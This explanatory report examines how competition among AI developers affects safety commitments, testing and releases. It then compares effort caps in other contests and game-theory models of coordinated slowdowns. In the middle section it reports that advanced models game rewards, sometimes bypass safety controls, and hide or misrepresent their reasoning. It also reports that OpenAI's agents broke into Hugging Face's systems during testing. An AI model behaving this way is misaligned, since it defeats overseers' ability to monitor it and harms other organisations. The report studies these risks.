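The best-documented change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic would instead publish safety roadmaps and issue risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Time magazine reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

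Anthropic gave competition as a reason. One of its executives told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July 8 revision.

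Companies may prefer to blame their rivals for a change they wanted anyway, and Anthropic had other reasons too. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. A board member quoted by Semafor favored a flexible approach over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Still, this is the strongest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself linked the two.

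Anthropic weakened a promise about its future conduct. The change did not by itself remove any test or safeguard from an existing model, and regular risk reports give outsiders more to examine. Safety would suffer if a model later became too dangerous for the available protections and Anthropic continued development because its rivals had. The old policy required a pause in that situation, while under the new one a pause depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead.

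A contract dispute around the same time showed how a competitor can undo a company's restraint. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its demands. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Competition let the department find another supplier at once, but it did not make Anthropic give in.

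### Shorter tests and better grades

Testing times fell sharply in the first years after ChatGPT's release. Outside testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

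OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness, though it matters for problems that people find only by experimenting with a model for a long time. Frequent releases make long tests harder to fit in. At Anthropic's pace in 2025, a six-month test of each model would have overlapped with two or three later releases.

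Outside safety ratings did not fall as testing times got shorter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has experts grade companies from A to F on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
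| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |

Most of these companies' grades improved during a year of intense competition. But the institute changed its questions between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. No company scored above a D in either 2025 edition for its plans to control AI smarter than people. The safety margin could therefore have shrunk even as grades rose, if capability grew faster than companies' precautions.

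The leaders also scored better than the companies behind them. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages companies to take risks, but the leaders also have more money for safety work and face more public scrutiny.

A newer and narrower rating covers companies' plans for containing an AI system that escapes its test environment. ZURB reports that Guidelight AI Standards gave OpenAI the highest score of five developers, 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of any plan. Companies may be silent about their plans for legal reasons that have little to do with competition. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise could face a claim of deceptive marketing.

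### Models too dangerous to release

More than two dozen sources told Axios that by late 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety controls. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

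Both problems can arise without competition. A company with no rivals would also struggle to control a system that could deceive its testers, although it could spend more time looking for a solution. The employees' account is mainly evidence that safety was falling behind capability. It does not show that companies were doing less safety work. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources is weak evidence of opinion across the two companies.

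Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an industry insider with a similar view, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The insider added that more senior employees were more concerned.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The company said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If so, a developer gave up some speed for safety during the race.

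Critics outside the companies accused Anthropic more directly. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include people who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to advocates of building it as fast as possible.

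Anthropic had faced a similar accusation in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. These claims could both be true, since a company can be more careful than its competitors and still move too fast.

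The number and fame of the signatories add little to the evidence about Anthropic's conduct. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is based on the February policy change, which anyone can check. The statement compares Anthropic's warnings with what it builds, but doesn't measure whether the company's models have become less safe.

### Delays and restricted releases

Competition does not always stop a leading AI developer from holding back a finished model. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, even though a close rival continued to sell its models. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

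The delay was short. On September 1, about three weeks after the delay was reported, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company loses much less by restricting one dangerous ability than by withholding the whole model, so it can take this kind of precaution even under strong competition.

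Accidents seem to have prompted the caution. During testing, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source in Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident began a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some testing to add monitoring and guardrails. These steps increased safety in absolute terms, but the companies took them only after their models had escaped.

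Government pressure can also lead a company to restrict a release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives asking for clear rules to replace case-by-case government decisions about who may use frontier models. Limiting access under official pressure does not show that a company would do so voluntarily.

A developer can keep a model from the public and still use it to move faster, so withholding a model is not always a sacrifice. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company regarded such exploratory models as a normal part of research. Withholding a model also does not fully protect the public, since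 the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

### A race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can improve safety. In what they call a race to the top, a successful developer adopts a good safety practice, and its rivals copy it because customers, employees or governments begin to expect it. For this to work, that developer has to stay near the frontier, because few companies would feel pressure to copy one that had dropped out.

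The best example is safety frameworks, which competition probably helped to spread, although governments were also pressing companies to publish such plans. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. A law can keep a practice in place even if the company that started it later wants to drop it.

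However, companies give up much less by writing a framework than by delaying a model, and cases of rivals copying a precaution that requires a large sacrifice are harder to find. OpenAI's delay of Astra could have been one, but Anthropic went ahead. Companies can also copy one another's retreats, and Anthropic gave others an example to follow when it abandoned its commitment to pause.

Customers sometimes reward caution. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. The refusal was also front-page news, so some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity rather than support for the company's principles. Businesses spend more on direct access to Anthropic's models than to any other company's. They may mainly be paying for the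 models' coding ability, but their spending at least shows that a reputation for safety need not drive buyers away.

Buyers also complain when safeguards get in their way. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September in response to criticism of their cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Reducing unnecessary refusals improves a product without making it more dangerous, as long as the company can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. If it can't, customer pressure may push it to allow both.

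A reputation for caution can also hurt a developer politically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A developer that expects one government to punish it for caution and another to reward it has less reason to lead a race to the top, whatever its competitors do.

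## Effort caps in other contests

If competition pushes everyone to spend too much or take too little care, one remedy is an effort cap, which limits what each competitor may spend, use or achieve. Governments, stock exchanges and sports bodies have tried such caps, or other rules with the same purpose, in contests outside AI. Some worked, but others failed because competitors found something else to spend on.

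### Why a cap can help

In a raffle-style contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals each spend 25 and expect to keep 25. If spending is capped at 10, each spends 10 and still has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects to keep 40. The cap saves the pair 30 in total.

As in any prisoner's dilemma, each rival could do better by breaking a promise to hold back. A cheat would expect to keep up to about 47. To deter cheating, someone has to check what both rivals spend, and the expected penalty has to be more than 7.

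Society still loses from the cap if each dollar of spending would have brought other people more than $1 in net benefits.

Other remedies can reduce effort by the same amount, but the savings go to different people.

| Remedy | Each rival's effort | Each rival expects to keep | Other people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Cap effort at 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Tax effort at 150% | 10 | 25 | 30 |
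| Cut the prize to 40 and give the rest away | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Give the winner 70 and the loser 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Change the rules so that doubling your effort gives you only a 57% chance of winning | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Robert Frank, who wrote about positional externalities, favors taxing positional spending over banning it. Under a tax, anyone with an unusually good reason can still spend more, and the government can use the revenue to lower other taxes. But in this example the government gets the whole saving, so the rivals would prefer a cap.

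Sharing the prize avoids the need to measure effort. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) shows that a winner-takes-all prize draws out the most effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the one before. But it also finds that making prizes more unequal can discourage effort, depending on how likely competitors are to be efficient, so a slightly more equal split does not always reduce effort.

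### How a cap can raise spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists who compete for a political prize, such as a government contract. The contest is an all-pay auction, in which the higher spender wins and neither lobbyist recovers what they spent. Suppose the contract is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 40 to the weaker one.

| | No cap | Cap of 19 |
|---|---|---|
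| Stronger lobbyist's average spending | 20 | 19 |
| Weaker lobbyist's average spending | 8 | 19 |
| Total | 28 | 38 |
| Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning | 80% | 50% |
| Average value of the contract to the winner | 88 | 70 |

Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist can always outbid the weaker one, so the weaker one stays out 60% of the time. With a cap of 19, the stronger lobbyist can do no better than tie if the weaker one also spends 19. The weaker one is willing to spend that much for an even chance of winning something worth 40, and total spending rises by 10.

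The contract also goes more often to the lobbyist that values it less. If all the spending is waste, the net gain to society falls from 60 to 32. A cap below 14 would reduce total spending, but the weaker lobbyist would still win half the time, and the savings would make up for that only if the cap were below 5. This assumes the contract is worth as much to society as to the lobbyist that wins it. Che and Gale point out that consumers are hard to organize and may spend too little on lobbying, in which case a cap that helps them win could be good.

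Caps can also attract newcomers. A third lobbyist who valued the contract at 36 would stay out if there were no cap. With a cap of 11, all three would compete and spend a total of 33.

This warning applies to contests that have a clear favorite and always go to the highest spender. If the first two lobbyists competed in a raffle-style contest instead, a cap of 19 would reduce their total spending from 28.6 to 27.6. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) add that governments usually set a cap before they know who will compete or how much each competitor wants to win. They show that a lower cap always reduces the total spending a government should expect in advance, even though it may raise spending in a particular contest.

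A more common problem is that competitors switch to something the cap doesn't cover. Pastine and Pastine summarize earlier research on lobbyists who can get around a limit on donations in less efficient ways. In the basic model, the limit doesn't change the policy. Lobbyists also spend as much as before, because the prize is worth as much, but more of their money goes into the less efficient methods. Lobbyists can also split up their donations. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that when American states limited what political action committees could give, the number of committees rose, except where the limits were very strict.

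### Private tutoring in South Korea and China

South Korea's most prestigious universities have few places, so families pay for tutoring to get their children ahead of other applicants. In 1980 the government banned private tutoring. Parents turned to a black market, where tutors charged extra for the risk of getting caught. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled the ban unconstitutional.

Officials later tried a narrower limit, an evening closing time for tutoring academies, or *hagwon*. Every regional education office had set one by 2009, and several then moved it earlier, usually to 10 p.m. A closing time is easy to check, and the government paid citizens to report academies that stayed open late.

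*Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2016) compared regions that tightened the curfew on tutoring academies with regions that did not, using survey data on 190,276 middle and high school students from 2009 to 2012. Spending at the academies fell, but there was no significant drop in total spending on tutoring or in the hours students spent on it. High school students from lower-income families seem to have switched to individual and small-group lessons, which cost more, though the evidence is borderline. High school students slept more where the curfew applied.

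In July 2021, China went further and ordered companies that taught school subjects to children in grades 1 to 9 to become nonprofits. It banned their lessons on weekends, on holidays, and after 8:30 p.m. on weekdays. It also limited homework to 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9, with lower limits for younger children. Within a year, the number of registered tutoring companies fell by more than 90%.

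But the government also wanted families to spend less and poorer children to have a fairer chance. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, surveyed 10,120 mothers in late 2023. To estimate how strictly each city enforced the rules, they counted official documents and news articles about inspections and violations. Families in stricter cities spent 18% to 62% more on tutoring than those in the least strict cities, mainly because more of them hired individual tutors. The poorest quarter of families did not increase their spending, and their children slipped in the class rankings even though their parents spent more time helping with schoolwork.

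Other evidence suggests that tutoring became less common nationally. Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) describes a household survey that found fewer children overall taking academic lessons outside school, while high-income families kept paying for underground ones. Both findings could be right, because Liu and colleagues only compare cities with each other. The rules applied everywhere, so this comparison cannot show what would have happened without the rules. Cities with more illegal tutoring may also have had more violations to report, although families in strict and lenient cities had behaved similarly before 2021.

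Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets* (2026) reports that overall family spending on education has not fallen since China's tutoring ban but has moved into the home. Sales of learning tablets and similar devices doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023) reports that the burden on many middle-class families grew.

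Both countries restricted one way of competing without changing the prize. Choi and Choi suggest admitting more students to good universities and improving vocational education, so that students who miss out on the top places would lose less.

### Slowing down stock traders

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose to remedy the speed race in stock trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and fills them at a single price. Being slightly faster then hardly matters. If the interval is a tenth of a second and one trader is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the rest, that trader's speed matters only when news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. The rest of the time, traders have to win business by offering better prices. The interval has to suit the market, because prices go out of date if it is too long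 and fast traders keep some of their advantage if it is too short.

Taiwan's stock exchange provided a test in reverse when it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones. After the switch, there was a 36.4% rise in the losses that traders risked by leaving an offer open while prices moved. Other costs fell, so the total cost of trading rose by only 5.1%.

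Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and concludes the opposite, that continuous trading made buying and selling cheaper. Citadel Securities is a large high-speed trading firm, so it has an interest in the answer. The pandemic also began around the time of the switch, which makes it hard to separate their effects in either comparison. Neither comparison measures how much traders spent on speed, so both are better evidence of how auctions affect investors than of whether auctions end the race.

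Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch, and exchanges earn more when people trade more, which helps explain why they prefer continuous trading. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. Several European exchanges hold periodic auctions, but according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), these run alongside continuous trading, where the speed race can continue.

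Some exchanges have added a short delay, or speed bump, instead. An equal delay for everyone does little to stop a race, since whoever would have arrived first still does. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) tested this with 56 students in groups of three. In each round, the students could spend part of an allowance on speed. The first to reach an offer won 100 coins, unless a computer had already withdrawn it. Delaying the students and the computer equally did not reduce spending on speed. Delaying only the students cut it by 20%, but they still spent most of their allowance because they were racing each other.

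IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average as IEX extended its delay to more stocks. But Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, point out that IEX updates the prices of some waiting orders immediately, so its delay favors people whose offers are already in place. They consider the evidence about effects on the market as a whole inconclusive, partly because IEX handles only about 2% of trading.

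### Formula One's cost cap

Formula One has limited what each team may spend on its car's performance since 2021. The limit started at $145 million and later fell to $135 million plus inflation. It rose to $215 million in 2026, but Barretto (2026) explains in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* that the increase was roughly neutral because the cap now covers more costs. The cap still excludes marketing and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid staff, so rich teams can outbid others for the best people.

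Spending is hard to measure. In Formula One, some employees divided their time between racing and other projects, and teams could decide how much of their pay to count toward the cap. Since 2026, a team has had to count the full cost of anyone who does any Formula One work. When Red Bull exceeded the 2021 cap by 1.6%, it had to pay a $7 million fine and give up 10% of its aerodynamic testing for a year. Losing the testing was probably the more serious penalty for such a rich team.

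Formula One's spending cap reduced effort. Straw's *Why F1's divisive 'necessary curveball' is worth fighting for* describes how the biggest teams had to downsize and make fewer parts. Smaller teams became more secure, and Barretto writes that a separate cap on engine spending helped bring in Audi and Ford and tempt Honda back. Formula One's growing popularity also contributed to these gains.

The cap's other aim was closer competition. *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots* (Straw, 2026) reports that four big teams still had 85% of the points in early 2026. They had built their wind tunnels and simulators before the cap and had already solved problems that smaller teams were still working on. To catch up, a team has to outspend the leaders for a while, which the cap prevents. Between 2021 and 2024, Formula One let the poorest teams spend an extra $20 million on facilities, compared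 with $6 million for the richest, but several teams thought this was far too little. Straw expects the cap to take more than a decade to have its full effect.

Formula One also limits aerodynamic testing, and allows lower-ranked teams more of it. In each testing period, the bottom team gets 368 wind tunnel runs and the top team gets 224. The extra runs help lower-ranked teams directly, although experienced teams learn more from each run.

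Researchers have struggled to isolate the cap's effect on the racing. Foghsgaard and Nymand, in *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, analyzed races from 1998 to 2023 and got ambiguous results. Prince, in *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, estimates that the spread of lap times shrank by 8.8% between 2021 and 2022. But Formula One introduced new car design rules in 2022, which may explain the change better than the cap does.

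### Battleships after 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five countries agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Limit in tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
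| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and to keep any later ones under 35,000 tons. The largest navies scrapped or canceled dozens of ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval officers could watch. A ship's exact weight was easier to hide, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

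The unequal limits roughly preserved the existing order of strength. This avoided the problem in Che and Gale's example, where an equal cap gives the weaker rival an even chance. But the limits also made Japan's lower rank official, which many Japanese naval officers resented.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies shifted their effort to building them. All five navies built cruisers close to the maximum of 10,000 tons. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree on a limit in 1927 and succeeded only in 1930. Even so, a cruiser cost much less than a battleship, so the treaty probably saved a great deal of money.

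The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race for well over a decade. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

### When caps worked

Caps saved the most when they covered things that were easy to observe and hard to replace. A tutoring academy's closing time and a navy's battleships are both easy to observe, but a family can easily switch to a private tutor, whereas a navy can't get the same firepower from cruisers. A cap can still help when substitutes exist, as long as they use up less than the cap saves.

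A cap also needs to cover every serious competitor. Formula One can enforce its cap because a team that rejects the rules cannot enter the championship. No single authority made all stock exchanges adopt batch auctions together, so an exchange that switched alone risked losing business to the others.

The limits had to change as competitors adapted. Formula One closed gaps in its accounting rules within a few years, while the naval powers took eight years to limit the number of cruisers. A cap is easier to revise when one body writes the rules than when several governments must agree.

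Weaker competitors also need a reason to accept the cap. Formula One's smaller teams became financially safer and got extra testing. Japan avoided an expensive race against a much richer country, but the treaty gave it no way to rise in rank. Japan left once its leaders decided they would do better without limits.

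## When rivals can stop together

An effort cap usually needs someone to enforce it. Coordinated restraint, in which several developers slow down or stop provided the others do too, can sometimes last without an enforcer. Whether it lasts depends on what each developer would do if it knew its rivals had stopped.

### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries developing AGI are in an assurance game.

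| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The outcome is stable if both players race or if both hold back. If they agree to hold back, neither gains by cheating, so they need reassurance more than penalties.

How much reassurance they need depends on the payoffs. Here, A does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will too. Suppose instead that mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. This is still an assurance game, but A would have to be at least 80% sure that B would hold back, so two players who both want to stop can easily fail to.

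### What the company heads said at Davos

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would like AI to advance more slowly. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered, "I think so," but added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

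In a joint session with Hassabis, Amodei said he wished AI would take five to ten years to match people at everything, as Hassabis expected, instead of the one or two he himself thought possible. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis at Google, a problem he was "very confident that we can work out."

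Accounts of the session differ on who said of a slower pace, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes the quote to Amodei, while a World Economic Forum transcript attributes it to Hassabis. Speech recognition software produced the transcript, so it may be wrong. Whichever account is right, Amodei had expressed the same wish earlier in the session.

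Transformer calls the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements fit an assurance game equally well, because players in both games prefer stopping together to racing together. The games differ in whether a player would keep going once everyone else had stopped. Asking Hassabis may not settle this, because he would have little reason to admit that he would keep going in secret.

The statements also required no sacrifice. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reposts a comment by the journalist Robert Wright that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected all his competitors to agree. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra that August, Anthropic did not follow, though a delay by one rival is very different from a worldwide pause. The Davos remarks are reasonable evidence that both men would welcome an agreement, but weak evidence that their companies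 would keep one that nobody enforced.

### How far a race goes before it stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that can turn into an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the risk of disaster at each moment, depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. It comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms stop.

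A firm keeps developing AI as long as the percentage gain in its profits from advancing exceeds the chance of disaster. Suppose its future profits are worth $100 billion, and another month of development would raise them by 3% but carry a 1% chance of disaster. Continuing would gain the firm about $3 billion and cost it about $1 billion in expected losses, so it continues even if its rival has stopped.

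With a 5% chance of disaster, the race is an assurance game. The expected loss of $5 billion outweighs the gain, so the firm would rather stop if its rival does too. But if the rival continues, stopping does not remove the danger, and the firm also falls behind.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the final level of technology falls between two limits. The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is the level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop.

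In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its product by 30% a year. Progress also wins customers from the rival, which is worth another 50% a year when the two firms are level. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year.

| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point if firms could not take each other's customers | 1.0 | 22% |
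| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

When the firms advance together, neither wins customers from the other, so their profits grow by 30% a year. But each acts as though it were gaining 80%, because it counts the customers it would win if its rival stopped. They can therefore keep advancing until the hazard reaches 80% a year.

The two firms go no further because a firm left alone at that point would choose to stop. So each can stop, knowing that the other will see it stop and do the same. But even two rational firms with perfect information about each other can run a 78% risk of disaster before they stop.

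The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm deciding whether to continue weighs only the danger that further development would add, so even a severe hazard gives it no reason to stop once the hazard has stopped growing. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". In the example above, two firms that are level would then never want to stop.

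### When news of a stop arrives late

Stopping first is riskier when the rival is slow to notice, because until it does, it keeps gaining customers and the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. Racing leads to disaster after an average of one year, and the firms discount future profits by 10% a year. If each firm now earns $10 billion a year, its prospects are as follows.

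| | Expected value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | $100 billion |
| Both race until disaster | $11.8 billion |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | $7.4 billion |

If detecting a stop takes more than 15 years on average, neither firm gains by stopping first, so endless racing becomes self-enforcing. The limit is this long because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. It is shorter in a less dangerous race, and would fall to seven years if disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12.

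Even with slow detection, both firms could stop at once if each expected the other to. With fast enough detection, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the upper limit. The expected overshoot shrinks as detection gets faster.

### How much trust is enough

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* defines trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a "crazy" type that races whatever happens. In the same example, there are three zones if detection takes two years on average.

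| Trust in the rival | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. The firms need little trust because the example is so dangerous. With a detection time of one year, racing is certain unless trust reaches 11%, but that threshold would be 25% if disaster took 20 months on average.

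Greater transparency can at first make stopping harder. Suppose the firms plan to stop on the same day, and each has 8% trust in the other. Each firm can stop as planned or keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

| Average time to detect a stop | Value of stopping as planned | Value of waiting for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $14.8 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 1 year | $14.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

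With a three-year delay, a firm that waits has a 75% chance of causing a disaster before it learns that its rival has stopped, so it does slightly better by stopping as planned. With a one-year delay, that chance falls to 50%, and waiting becomes the better choice. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops.

If detection takes less than about six months, a firm starts to benefit from stopping first, because a rational rival will soon respond. For firms with this little trust, a large improvement in monitoring would therefore help, but a modest one could be worse than no improvement at all.

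### Slowing to the speed of safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and speed up again at any time. A safety threshold, representing safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays at or below the threshold. If the technology passes the threshold, the danger persists, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

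Two evenly matched firms that pace themselves race up to the threshold, then advance only as fast as safety improves. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause. If they are far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether slowing down is worth losing its lead.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 50%, and the same progress by its rival lowers them by 30%. Firms discount the future by 25% a year, safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and the hazard is the same however far the firms are above the threshold.

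- If the hazard is below 10% a year, they race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between 10% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 25%, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together, which is half of the 20% a year they would gain if both went at full speed. The upper limit is what one firm gains from its own extra speed. Above that limit, a leading firm would benefit from slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall to 4% and 10%, because the firms would give up less profit by pacing.

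In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched firms would be 16% better off pacing than racing, but a firm with a small lead would lose about 1.5% by slowing down while its rival kept racing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A firm whose progress stays secret until it deploys a model can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example with limits of 10% and 25%, the longest pause and the longest period of secrecy depend on the hazard.

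| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest pause that level firms would accept | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 12% a year | 7 months | 11 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months | 28 months |
| 20% a year | 24 months | 71 months |

At hazards above 25%, pacing can survive any period of secrecy. At lower hazards, firms could make pacing easier by revealing internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organization METR, could do this. Faster detection helps in this model only because neither firm suspects the other of being irrational.

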